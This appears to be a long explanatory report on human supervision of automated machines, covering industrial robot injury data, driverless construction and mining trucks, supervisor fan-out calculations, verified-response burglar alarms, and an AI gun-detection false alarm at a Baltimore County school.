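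Some robots work without a fence or a light curtain because their designers accept that they will touch people. IBF Solutions explains that the new standard limits the force and pressure of this contact. The standard distinguishes between an arm that pushes someone who can move away and one that traps a hand against a table. It also sets lower requirements for a separate class of robots that are too weak to pose a significant hazard. Limiting force and pressure removes the need to calculate a stopping distance, but safety still depends on what the robot is holding, since even a low-force arm can cut someone with a sharp sheet of metal.

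### What the deaths and injuries show

Layne, a researcher at the US government's workplace safety research institute (NIOSH), found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. The national census of fatal work injuries had no code for robots, so he searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and then read each case. In 34 of the 41 cases, the robot was fixed in place. In 32 of the 41, it made contact with the victim while moving under its own power.

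Somebody was doing maintenance on the robot in 24 of the 41 cases, or 58.5%. The records describe the task in 17 of these, and 12 of those 17 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The technician with the stuck casting is therefore close to the typical victim. Layne recommends full power shutdown and lockout for such work. His cases support this, although we can't tell from a count of deaths how many people lockout has saved.

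Maintenance was involved in 8 of 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 16 of 22 in the second. It may have become a larger part of the problem as guarding improved. But the descriptions of the deaths also became more detailed, particularly after 2011, so Layne treats his shares as minimum estimates. He also thinks his search probably missed some deaths.

Injuries that people survive are rather different. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly breaking legs and feet. A sensor designed to detect a walking person may well miss a finger, and the researchers call for guards and collision-avoidance systems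 that can detect individual extremities.

The largest collection, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), covers milder injuries. Of its 1,076 claims, 85% involved no more than seven days off work, and only one was for a death. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 58% of the claims, but a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts while loading a robot, and a tenth from falls, slips and trips. An interlock would have prevented few of those falls, which made up 30% of the total cost.

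Suresh and colleagues classify three quarters of the claims as "collaborative". This seems mostly to mean that the injured people were working with the robot in some way, as one would expect. The category includes assembly, welding and materials handling, and the data begin in 2001, when robots designed to touch people were rare, so the figure does not mean that such robots caused three quarters of the injuries.

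The number of claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and the researchers suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. This is plausible, particularly since robots were becoming more common. But the researchers could not calculate injury rates, because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. Many of the largest firms also insure themselves and do not appear in the data, so a large car maker that switched to self-insurance would have reduced the number of claims even if its workers were no safer.

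The same gap limits what we can conclude from Layne's 58.5%. If maintenance takes up 5% of the hours that people spend near robots, an hour of maintenance is about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work. If it takes up half the hours, the ratio is only 1.4. The count of deaths is compatible with both, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent on each kind of work. The case for protecting maintenance workers doesn't depend on the ratio, but a plant manager deciding whether to send technicians in more often would want to know it.

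Universal Robots does report a rate of 0.00043 accidents per robot per year for Germany in 2020, or about one accident a year for every 2,300 robots. The company says the rate has been improving by 6 to 7% a year. The figure needs some caution because the company sells robots and argues for more automation in the same article, but its main weakness here is that it measures accidents per robot. In an unstaffed factory, hundreds of robots may run for weeks with nobody near them, which would lower the rate even if each visit to a cell were as dangerous as before. Accidents per entry, or per hour inside the fence, would be a much better measure, and a factory with interlocked gates could easily collect the data.

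### Robots that can walk out of the cell

Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Humanoid identities in carmaking* reports that a humanoid robot from Figure has completed eleven months of work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It also reports that Boston Dynamics' Atlas is working in a Hyundai facility and that Tesla is adding Optimus robots at Fremont, California. These machines weaken an assumption behind the whole procedure for entering a cell, namely that the robot stays where it is.

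Humanoid robots also lack an obvious safe state. A robot arm with good brakes can stop and hold its position, but a machine balancing on two legs may fall when it loses power, possibly onto the person the stop was supposed to protect. In 2025, experts at ISO were drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Without such a standard, each manufacturer has to show from its own risk assessment how the robot can stop safely, for instance by crouching before the motors switch off. The simplest interim solution is to fence the humanoid in like any other robot, although this removes much of the reason for buying one.

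Kumar Sokka, the chief executive of Acre Security, argues in the same article that factories should treat a humanoid robot as a worker with a badge. The badge would specify the robot's software version and current task, and open only the doors it needs for that task. If the software changed, the plant would check the permissions again, because "a changed robot is effectively a different worker on your floor". Sokka's company sells access-control systems, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The proposal is still sensible, but it addresses only part of the problem, because a locked door doesn't protect anyone in the same room as the robot.

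Badges might matter most at the gate of another robot's cell. The restart procedure relies on a person to look inside, close the gate and press the reset button. A humanoid robot with working hands could close the gate and press the button without understanding why someone must look inside first. A factory that uses humanoids should keep them away from reset controls or require something they do not carry, such as a technician's key. Padlocks would still work unless the robot had been taught to remove them.

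### Who approves what the factory makes

Gates, light curtains and padlocks protect people from the machines. A general-purpose factory, with 3D printers, milling machines and robots that can make almost any part, could also harm people through its products. An interlock protects the technician in the same way whether the cell is making bicycle parts or gun parts, so someone has to decide whether the factory should accept the order.

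American federal law on gun manufacture mostly regulates the maker. A business that manufactures firearms for sale needs a licence, but a person who may legally own a gun can generally make one for personal use, unless state law forbids it. A 3D printer makes this much easier for people without a workshop. Legislators in several states, including New York and California, have therefore proposed that printers themselves detect designs for gun parts and block them from being printed.

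A strict check of this kind would block harmless orders, because many gun parts look like ordinary tubes, springs and brackets. A lenient one would miss orders from a customer who altered the design slightly or spread the parts over several factories. The check examines only a part's shape, whereas a person can ask who the customer is, what the finished product does and why the order leaves out one obvious component.

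Human approval is more practical for orders than for a robot's movements, because an order takes hours or days to produce and a few minutes' delay hardly matters. At Xiaomi, approval of one design covers a production run of perhaps millions of phones. A workshop that receives 200 different orders a day would need almost 17 hours of work to give each one five minutes, or about two full-time reviewers. Software could reduce this work by passing routine orders from known customers and holding the rest for a person to review. The reviewer should probably not be the production manager, who has an incentive to keep the machines busy.

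## How are driverless construction machines supervised?

A factory can bolt its fence to the floor, and its engineers can measure once how far a light curtain must stand from the robot. On a building site, the work moves the ground, so a correctly placed boundary may run through an open trench a few days later. 茂木, 山口 and 油田 (2023) point out in *建設機械施工における安全確保に関する一考察* that sites also differ from one another and change daily with the weather. They argue that this makes earthworks harder to automate than manufacturing, and that daily safety still has to depend on operators and workers.

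A distance that is safe on dry ground can be too short in rain. BHP blamed heavy rain when two driverless trucks lost traction and collided on a haul road at its Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, although one was travelling at only about 14 kilometres per hour and the other at 27. Workers on foot are also harder to keep away from machines than in a factory, because much of the digging prepares the ground for their work. A pipe layer, for example, has to step into the trench soon after the bucket leaves it.

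厚生労働省's *機械の無人運転における安全確保等に関する専門家検討会 中間とりまとめ* (2026), an expert panel's interim report for Japan's labour ministry, distinguishes sites where people and driverless machines mix from zones that people enter only when something has gone wrong. According to the report, the chance that somebody enters such a zone depends on how often people come to the boundary from the surrounding area and how reliably the barrier turns them back. If ten people a day approach a row of cones and 99% of them turn back, somebody gets in about every ten days. The contractor then has to consider how likely the machine is to hit that person and how serious the injury would be.

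Under the panel's scheme, a zone may change from one working day to the next, and the contractor may lift it for part of the day. Once it is lifted, the stricter measures for mixed work apply. A circle that moves with the machine, such as "five metres around the excavator", does not count as a zone. A contractor who wants to rely on the zone alone for protection needs an outside assessment of how well it keeps people out.

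### Driving, watching and standing beside the machine

People can supervise a construction machine with an empty cab in two ways. In remote driving, a driver controls the machine from a distance while watching camera images. In autonomous work, the machine controls itself, and people only start or restart it, watch it and stop it in an emergency. The Japanese panel still classes a machine as remotely driven if it makes some movements by itself, provided the driver always keeps control and can step in at once.

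The panel would allow a remote driver only one machine at a time, because driving takes continuous attention. A person who watches autonomous machines may supervise several, depending on the type of machine and the risk. If one gets stuck and the supervisor takes over its controls, she becomes a driver and must hand the others to a colleague or stop them.

Remote driving is still more common than autonomous operation in Japan. The infrastructure ministry counted 41 remotely driven projects and nine autonomous ones in fiscal year 2025, according to 国土交通省's *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025年度）の取組成果をまとめました* (2026). Both numbers had roughly doubled in a year. Contractors use remote driving mainly for disaster recovery, where a second landslide could bury a driver, and autonomous machines mainly for large, repetitive jobs such as dams.

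Small robots that drill ceilings or mark wall positions on a floor usually have a worker beside them to supervise. The worker can see the robot directly and reach its stop button, so a lost radio link or a dirty camera matters much less. But the worker is also the person the robot is most likely to hurt, so this arrangement is reasonable for a light, slow machine but not for a 22-tonne excavator.

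### Four layers and what each one misses

Japan's infrastructure ministry (国土交通省) published the fullest public rules for autonomous sites, *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0*, in 2024. They are guidance, and a contractor may substitute measures that reduce the risk equally well. The rules divide a site into an unmanned area where the machines work, a manned area, and a buffer between them that neither people nor machines normally enter. The buffer must be wide enough to contain a machine that moves unexpectedly, unless a strong fence or the terrain would stop it. Crewed dump trucks may enter a relay zone on the boundary to load or unload, but their drivers must stay in the cab and nobody may walk there.

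Much of this boundary exists only as coordinates. The machine works out its position from satellite signals and stops if it leaves the permitted area. This layer does not detect people. It also needs a generous margin, because the bucket of a large excavator can reach roughly ten metres from the centre of the machine, and a machine sliding on wet clay may cross the line with its brakes on. The contractor has to tell everyone on the site before moving the boundary, because anyone who misses the news may follow a route that is no longer safe.

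Person detection is supposed to catch people near the machine, but its range can be short. 国土交通省's *建設機械施工の自動化・遠隔化に係る現場検証* describes a Japanese trial in which a remotely driven excavator could detect objects within about 2.5 metres of its sides and rear, at heights between 0.6 and 1.8 metres. Its 270-degree coverage left out the quarter circle in front, where the bucket is. The system looked for people in safety vests, so it might miss a worker without one, or one who was kneeling.

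Even a correct detection may leave little time. If the excavator reverses at one metre per second towards a man standing still, it covers the 2.5 metres in 2.5 seconds. If he is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed in the light-curtain example, they meet in just under one second.

The Japanese rules only advise contractors to consider whether a machine needs person detection. There is some reason for this, since nobody should be in the unmanned area. The association of Japanese machine makers told the labour ministry's panel that a machine cannot prevent every contact by itself and that contractors have to keep people out. EU law offers manufacturers a similar choice between an enclosed zone and detection, but cones are a weak enclosure, so a site that relies on them should also have detection.

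Workers can also carry a radio stop, a portable emergency-stop button. In ForConstructionPros' *Rethinking Construction Safety in the Age of Robotics and Physical AI*, a vendor says wearable safety devices of this kind are as essential as hard hats. In the Japanese trial, a guard at the boundary carried the button. A guard can notice things that sensors aren't set up to detect, such as a colleague's leg behind a pile of pipes. But a radio stop protects workers only if they or a colleague see the danger in time, and a worker won't press the button if an excavator swings round behind him unseen.

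A radio stop can also fail because its battery is flat or a concrete wall blocks the signal. Engineers can make the handset transmit constantly and the machine stop when it loses the signal. But the machine then halts every time the guard walks behind a wall, and if this happens often enough, somebody will want to switch the system off. Japanese contractors told the labour ministry's panel that they ask for several independent ways to stop a machine: its own sensors, buttons in the cab and on handsets, and signals from outside equipment such as a laser barrier.

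The last layer is an automatic halt when the link to the control room fails. Japan's infrastructure ministry, 国土交通省, requires this and an emergency-stop system. The machine must stay still, though its engine may keep running. After the link returns, it may move only once somebody has confirmed that the surroundings are safe. The rules set no limit on how long the link can be down before the machine reacts, and a truck at 40 kilometres per hour travels 11 metres every second. The halt also doesn't protect against a bad command sent over a working link.

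ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), or ISO 17757, is an international standard that sets safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earthmoving and mining. It also covers the surrounding systems and infrastructure, so a contractor cannot meet it just by buying a suitable machine. ISO confirmed the standard in 2024. According to BSI's *Earth-moving machinery and mining*, it covers underground machines but not remote control, which has its own standard, ISO 15817. A machine that works autonomously until a person takes over remotely therefore falls under both standards, with the handover at the boundary between them.

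### A dam as a production line

Kajima, a large Japanese contractor, has avoided many of these difficulties by choosing its sites well. It builds dams from cemented sand and gravel, which trucks deliver, bulldozers spread and rollers compact in layers. The work takes place on a broad, open surface where people have little reason to be on foot. *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®によるDXソリューション* (出石 and 浜本, 2024) reports that three people run 14 driverless machines at Naruse Dam, in northern Japan, from a control room several hundred kilometres away.

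That is nearly five machines per person if all three are on duty together. But the two Kajima managers also write that the team works in shifts, day and night, so each person on duty may supervise more. Kajima's (鹿島建設) award application, *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025), states that one controller handles up to seven driverless dump trucks. The Kajima, Maeda and Takenaka Civil Engineering joint venture announced 20 to 30 machines for the whole dam on its project page, *A4CSEL*.

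Kajima's machines carry out tasks too quickly for a supervisor to approve each one. The company's scheduling software has planned 12 hours of work for about 30 machines, divided into some 1,500 tasks. A single supervisor in the loop would have to approve a task every 29 seconds for the entire shift. Instead, the software compares progress with the plan and flags deviations, and the supervisors stay on the loop.

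The trucks at Naruse also reverse for up to 600 metres from the loading point to the bulldozers, which few human drivers could do, so they don't have to turn round. On a site shared with workers on foot, this would alarm anyone who judges a truck's direction by the way it faces. At Naruse it is mostly an advantage, since nobody should be walking behind the trucks.

出石 and 浜本 write that the system worked at Naruse without an accident from 2020 until their article appeared in July 2024. This is the company's own account, and it omits the hours worked and the number of times people entered the area. Still, four years of heavy earthmoving without an accident is a respectable record, and it suggests that keeping people out works well on sites where this is possible.

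An ordinary site needs more flexibility. At a land-development project near Sendai, one person in the same control room handled a driverless bulldozer, a driverless roller and four dump trucks with drivers. The supervisor worked for the earthmoving subcontractor and had taken only a short training course, whereas Kajima had previously used its own staff. This was more machines per person than at Naruse, but four of the six had a driver who could brake for a pedestrian.

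Kajima had no law or manual to follow, so it wrote its own operating rules. Its managers ask for rules that also establish who is liable after an accident. The infrastructure ministry (国土交通省) has since tested its safety rules on four real projects, including Naruse, and planned a second version, according to its *本年度の取り組みについて*.

Bedrock Robotics' excavators in the United States are harder to judge. They reportedly work on "a number of sites", but the report gives no ratio of machines to supervisors. They have also been digging with empty cabs for only a few months, which is too short for a useful accident record. An excavator may have to dig a foundation one week and load trucks the next, so the good results from Naruse may not apply.

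### How two mines lost track of their trucks

Mines have used driverless haul trucks for much longer. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, a Curtin University study, draws on 998 safety-related incidents recorded from 2013 onward at one Western Australian mine. The count includes trucks with and without drivers, so it cannot by itself show which are safer. According to the trucking magazine Fully Loaded, people control the state's driverless trucks from rooms at the mines and in Perth. The regulator told the magazine that these operators must be competent and that someone must check conditions on site.

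The regulator's incident reports are more informative than the totals because they explain how several layers failed together. In WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, a control-room operator on a night shift directed a driverless truck to turn right and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart had a display for following the truck's path, but he wasn't fully aware of where the truck was about to go. He tried to get out of the way too late, and the collision caused him minor injuries and significantly damaged the truck.

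Most of the layers worked as designed. The truck was inside its permitted area, the link was up, and the truck detected the water cart, but the truck was travelling at about 40 kilometres per hour and could not respond in time. The control system also allowed the supervisor's order. The weak point was the procedure for adding roads, which allowed the map to change without any change on the ground. A sign at the intersection would have been a cheap remedy, but a rule that no road opens in the software until someone has marked it would have been better.

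WorkSafe WA's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* describes the second case, which began when a communications trailer that provided the wireless network in part of a mine failed. Two driverless trucks stopped because other vehicles nearby had dropped off the network, and the system keeps trucks out of a protective "bubble" around any such vehicle. The trucks were still connected, but staff believed that they had lost their connection and could not resume work, so the mine sent two operators to drive them away by hand.

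Staff then deactivated those vehicles one after another. When the last vehicle's bubble disappeared, the trucks were free to move. Each truck sounded its horn twice and drove off to carry out its previous order while the operators were trying to board. One operator climbed into one truck's cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

Nobody had ordered the trucks to start. The case resembles that of OSHA's robot, which resumed its programme when a worker cleaned its light sensor, except that here the trigger was an action at another vehicle. The trucks were only waiting in "exception" mode, rather than in the "suspended" mode in which people can approach them. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not look at the lights. The regulator suspects that earlier network faults had made the operators used to trucks standing still for no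 serious reason. The trucks also failed to detect a person who was about to board.

The original 2021 version of WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* recommends that mines define the safe states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also suggests moving stranded trucks by remote control, so that nobody has to walk up to them. A factory technician would lock out a robot before touching it, and a haul truck needs an equivalent that works from the ground, such as a switch that the operator turns and locks before climbing the ladder.

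Restarts after an outage have caused problems at other mines too. After a driverless truck and an excavator collided at Goonyella, in Queensland, the state's mine inspectorate advised managers to review their procedures for starting up after an outage, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. The chief inspector of coal mines told the magazine that the equipment had no defects. The procedure for restarting machines after an automatic halt therefore deserves as much care as the halt itself.

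### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. Their formula amounts to

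fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an excavator runs for 12 minutes between interventions (its neglect time) and each intervention takes 2 minutes. After dealing with one excavator, the supervisor has 12 minutes before it needs her again, which is enough time to deal with six others. She can therefore supervise 12 / 2 + 1 = 7 excavators, which is her fan-out. A remotely driven machine has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one, which agrees with the Japanese panel's limit.

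One supervisor can handle seven machines only if they need help one at a time. If an intervention takes 2 minutes, a machine that stops 30 seconds after another has to wait 90 seconds, which also delays any machines queued behind it. The figures below use queueing theory to calculate these delays. They assume that machines stop at random, that interventions vary in length around an average of 2 minutes, and that the supervisor handles them in the order the machines stop.

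| Machines per supervisor | Stops that occur while she is busy | Average wait before she begins | Machines running on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 38 seconds | 2.5 |
| 4 | 41% | 65 seconds | 3.2 |
| 7 | 74% | 3.2 minutes | 4.9 |

With seven machines, nearly three stops in four occur while the supervisor is dealing with another machine. If every stopped machine waits safely, the only loss is production, which a contractor might accept because seven machines still get more done than four. The danger comes when a machine keeps moving because its detector has missed something that only the supervisor could notice. The formula includes no time for watching. At a fan-out of seven, she would spend the whole shift going from one stopped machine to the next and never look at those that appear to be working well.

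The Japanese rule on takeovers could reduce the number further. Suppose every intervention means driving one machine remotely and no colleague is free to watch the rest, so all seven stop each time. For every 12 minutes of work, the machines would need seven interventions and stand still for 14 minutes. On average, only 3.2 of the seven would be running.

Experiments also suggest that the simple formula is too optimistic. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested it in 2004 with simulated robots that searched for targets among obstacles. They first measured neglect time by letting a robot run alone until it got stuck, but this gave much longer times than actual use did. People redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to measuring how long a robot was active between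 commands.

They also divided interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. If an intervention takes 3 minutes instead of 2 because the supervisor has to recall what an excavator was doing, the number of machines given by the formula falls from seven to five.

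Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, used a simulation of several drones to add waiting times to such predictions. This lowered the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because operators lost track of the situation and didn't realise that a drone needed attention. Even in a highly automated system, where people stepped in only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%. The same reductions would cut seven excavators to between two and four. Simulated drones are only loosely comparable to machines on a construction site, but an excavator supervisor can lose track in much the same way.

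*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor believes it can. In its study, the two most common formulas for fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, both gave numbers that were too high. A supervisor who checks each excavator every 6 minutes, although it could run for 12, has a fan-out of four. Better machines would not raise her fan-out until she trusted them more, but Bedrock or Kajima could raise it just by giving supervisors good evidence of when the machines fail.

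Kajima's limit of seven trucks per controller happens to match the example, but we can't tell whether one controller can comfortably supervise seven without knowing how often the trucks at Naruse need attention. The table's averages also leave out the worst case, because they assume that machines stop independently of one another. A failed communications trailer can stop all of them at once. If the supervisor needs 2 minutes for each of seven machines, the last would wait 12 minutes, and a site manager under pressure might send people out to fetch it. A contractor should therefore set the number of machines by how many the supervisor can handle when the network fails, and keep people away from the stopped machines until she has dealt with each one.

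## When may a security system sound an alarm or lock a door by itself?

An *automatic response* is anything a security system does after a detection without waiting for a person. Whether it is acceptable depends mostly on how often the detections are right and how much harm a mistake does. An excavator that halts for a flapping tarpaulin delays the contractor by a few minutes, but a burglar alarm set off by a cat may bring two police officers across town, and a lock that holds at the wrong moment can trap people in a fire. According to decades of police records, burglar alarms are almost never right.

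### Burglar alarms are nearly always false

Police in the United States responded to about 36 million alarm activations in 2002, at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for police departments. Most came from burglar alarms. Between 94 and 98% of alarm calls were *false alarms*, meaning that there was no threat. These data are more than twenty years old, and the guide's local figures vary. In Dallas, 2.8% of 62,000 alarm calls in 2004 were valid, while in Salt Lake City only 0.3% of the calls that police attended in 1999 resulted from crime.

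Newer figures are no better. Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* counts about 13,000 burglar alarm calls in 2023, fewer than 4% of which were linked to a confirmed crime. CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false* reports that the city's police analysed nearly 9,100 calls from the same year. Only 39 (0.43%) led to a police report, and only six involved a real alarm, a break-in under way or a suspect nearby.

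These counts may somewhat understate how often alarms are genuine. A burglar who hears the siren and runs may leave no evidence, and the police then record a false alarm even though the system worked. But Pittsburgh would have needed about 500 such cases in one year for even 6% of its alarms to have been genuine.

Sensors often work correctly when they set off a false alarm. The Center's guide lists wrong keypad codes, open windows, roaming pets and helium balloons among the causes of false alarms, and it cites a British study in which users' errors caused about half of all activations. If a cashier comes back to a closed shop for her keys, the motion detector correctly registers a person moving. A more accurate motion detector would not prevent this false alarm, because it still could not distinguish an employee from an intruder.

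Each false alarm takes about 20 minutes of police time, usually for two officers. *Verified Alarm Solutions Staffing Problems* reports that in Fremont, California, 12 of roughly 7,000 alarms in 2004 were for actual burglaries. Responding to all of them took 5,000 working hours and cost $600,000, or $50,000 for each burglary.

### Making somebody check first

Some cities have therefore adopted *verified response*, under which police attend a burglar alarm only after someone has confirmed it in person or on video. Typically the alarm company sends a private guard to look, or an operator checks the video. Panic buttons and hold-up alarms are exempt because a person has already decided to press them.

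Salt Lake City adopted verified response in 2000. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, its police gained the equivalent of five full-time officers and reached other callers faster. Cities with verified response typically receive about 90% fewer alarm calls. Suppose a city used to receive 100 calls, three of them real. If ten calls remain, including all three real ones, the share that are real rises from 3% to 30%. The guide does not report how many calls about real burglaries are also lost, so 30% is the best case.

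The kind of check matters a lot. Some companies have an operator listen to live sound from the building instead of looking, but a thud in an empty shop could be a burglar or a falling box. London's police found that 80% of the alarms confirmed this way were still false, and Fremont's police put the figure at 96%.

Seattle has accepted only alarms with supporting evidence since 1 October 2024. The City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring* lists audio, video, panic alarms and eyewitnesses as acceptable evidence. Accepting audio seems lenient given the record elsewhere. By October 2025 the trade magazine Security Business (2025) was telling alarm companies that they could no longer assume police would come.

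The alarm industry's main objection to verified response is that burglars will take advantage of it. In Akron, Ohio, the police chief said that 98% of 10,000 yearly alarm calls were false, and the department publicly announced that it would stop responding. Security Today's *To Verify or Not to Verify* (2015) quotes Jon Sargent as saying that people were then "being broken into like crazy". Sargent worked for an alarm company and spoke to police forces on behalf of the Security Industry Alarm Coalition, the industry's lobby. Willis reports in the magazine *POLICE* that Detroit's police said data from cities with verified response showed no clear trend towards more burglaries. The police were defending their own policy, so neither side is neutral, but the police did cite data from several cities.

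The Center's guide partly supports both. Alarms are among the most effective deterrents to burglary, perhaps even when a house has only an alarm company's sticker and no alarm, so announcing that nobody will come could make them deter less. But one study found that police were more likely to catch burglars in the act at premises without alarms, where the call usually came from a witness such as a neighbour.

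An industry campaign page, *Act before it is too late in Seattle!*, asks readers whether they want to risk being in the 4% whose alarm is real. The question is fair, because 4% of 13,000 calls a year is 520, and some of the victims will have no camera or witness. The policy leaves them without help, at least until a guard arrives, to free officers for other emergencies.

Bosch (2024) reports that the police sent their letter to security companies on 13 September, giving them 18 days to prepare. The chief executive of Washington Alarm, a Seattle company, told FOX 13 Seattle that the industry could not visit and upgrade 65,000 alarm systems in that time (*Seattle Police*). This is a good argument for starting the policy later, but not against the policy itself. Washington Alarm also said that Dallas and San Jose had tried verified response and rejected it, according to The Post Millennial's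 *Seattle cops won't respond to alarm calls without supporting evidence*.

The industry would rather reduce false alarms and have police keep responding. The Electronic Security Association's *Cutting False Alarms Without Cutting Safety* recommends training users and sharing responsibility through local ordinances. Many places require alarm companies to phone two numbers before calling the police, which cuts false calls by 25 to 40%. However, the person who answers may be away and unable to see the shop. In the example of 100 calls, a 40% cut would leave 58 false alarms and three real ones, so only about 5% of the remaining calls would be real.

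Most of the people in the dispute over verified response have something to sell or a budget to protect. SDM's *Sonitrol Releases Verified Response Study; SIAC Responds* describes a survey of 20 police departments that had used verified response for over a year, and the survey came from Sonitrol, which sells verified alarms. The fall in police workload is well supported, but the effect on burglary is not settled.

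### How sure must a system be before it acts?

A short calculation shows why the same unreliable alarm may sound a siren but should not do much more. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, B the benefit of responding to a real threat, and C the harm of responding to a false one. On average, responding gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile only if

pB > (1 − p)C

Dividing both sides by B and by (1 − p) gives the most harm that a mistaken response may do, compared with the benefit of a correct one:

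C / B < p / (1 − p)

If 2% of ordinary burglar alarms are real, a false response must do less than 1/49 (0.02 / 0.98) as much harm as a correct response prevents. If 6% are real, the limit is about 1/16.

If p is 4%, the limit is 1/24. If a siren saves the shop $2,400 by frightening a burglar away, a false siren may then do up to $100 of harm. A false siren annoys the neighbours for a few minutes, which is probably within that limit.

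A police visit is harder to justify. The American figures for 2002 work out at $50 per activation, which would be within the limit if each visit to a real burglary saved the full $2,400. But the Center's first guide mentions reports by Australian police and insurers that most burglaries are over within five minutes. If officers arrive in time to prevent the loss in one burglary out of ten, B falls to $240 and the limit to $10, so the visit costs five times the limit. A guard or a camera can make the visit worthwhile again by raising p.

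A device that broke an intruder's arm would fail by a wide margin. At a p of 4%, it would break the arms of 24 innocent people for every intruder. These calculations explain why a siren passes and a device that injures people does not, but they are only an illustration, because the $2,400 is invented and the formula assumes that an injury to a cleaner can be weighed against a shopkeeper's savings at all.

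The formula decides whether to respond, and a second one is needed to decide whether the system should respond *by itself*. The alternative is usually to wait for a person to check, not to do nothing. Let L be the part of the benefit that the delay loses. If the person judges correctly, acting automatically is better than waiting only if

pL > (1 − p)C

For a siren, L is large because a burglar can leave with the goods while a guard looks for the right camera. If a check takes two minutes and police need ten to arrive, L is a much smaller share of the benefit of sending them. Sending armed officers to the wrong person can also do very great harm. This suggests that a machine may sound the siren by itself, but a person should decide whether to send officers.

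### A crisp packet at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's school district in Maryland uses a system that roughly follows this plan. Its software, from the American company Omnilert, searches security-camera images for guns. Omnilert claims that a detection can also trigger automatic responses such as locking doors. The district bought the software in 2023 for $2.66 million, and no other company bid, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023). At the time, Omnilert's spokesperson said that there had never been an active shooter at a customer's site using the software, though the software had led to one arrest.

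Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained staff in the district's safety department review each alert from the software and either validate or cancel it. They notify the police if they validate the alert, and nothing more should happen if they cancel it. Principals also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their awareness.

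On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun, with 90% confidence, according to the students' lawsuit. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026) gives the fullest account of the lawsuit, and no court has yet ruled on its claims. The article says that Omnilert's monitoring team looked at an image and passed the alert on.

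The alert reached the district at 7:04 pm. Within two minutes, the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant who worked with the schools had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. An automatic notice of the cancellation went to everyone who had received the alert.

At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars came, and officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no gun.

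Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings the following month. Fifteen people, ten of them from the police, had received the alert. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused the video to enlarge the image. The inspector found that zooming in like this on a phone could make someone miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed that text only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

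According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawsuit claims instead that the principal overrode the cancellation, and their lawyer asks whether she had the authority to do so. The inspector's account relies partly on what the principal said about herself, but it also gives a believable explanation of how it happened. A court may have to decide between the two accounts.

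The three officials quickly and correctly rejected the alert, even though the system had reported 90% confidence. The failure came afterward, because the cancellation was only a message and could not protect anyone who had not read it. The original alert still opened normally on the principal's phone 13 minutes after it was sent and 11 minutes after the reviewers had rejected it.

A cancellation could instead stay in force, as an emergency stop does, even for people who don't know about it. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". If the cancellation had worked this way, the principal's link would have opened a notice that the reviewers had found no gun. This would have helped whether the principal missed the cancellation or ignored it, because the resource officer would also have received an alert marked as cancelled instead of a screenshot without that label.

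The police had a second chance to catch the error. A police sergeant had helped to cancel the alert, but the precinct treated the resource officer's call as a new report, separate from the alert. The lawsuit also claims that the responding officers had the picture of Allen with the bag but did not look at it properly before drawing their guns. In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, a lawyer for the students told Kelleher that people had let AI "substitute for their judgment", which may well be true of the officers but is not true of the three reviewers.

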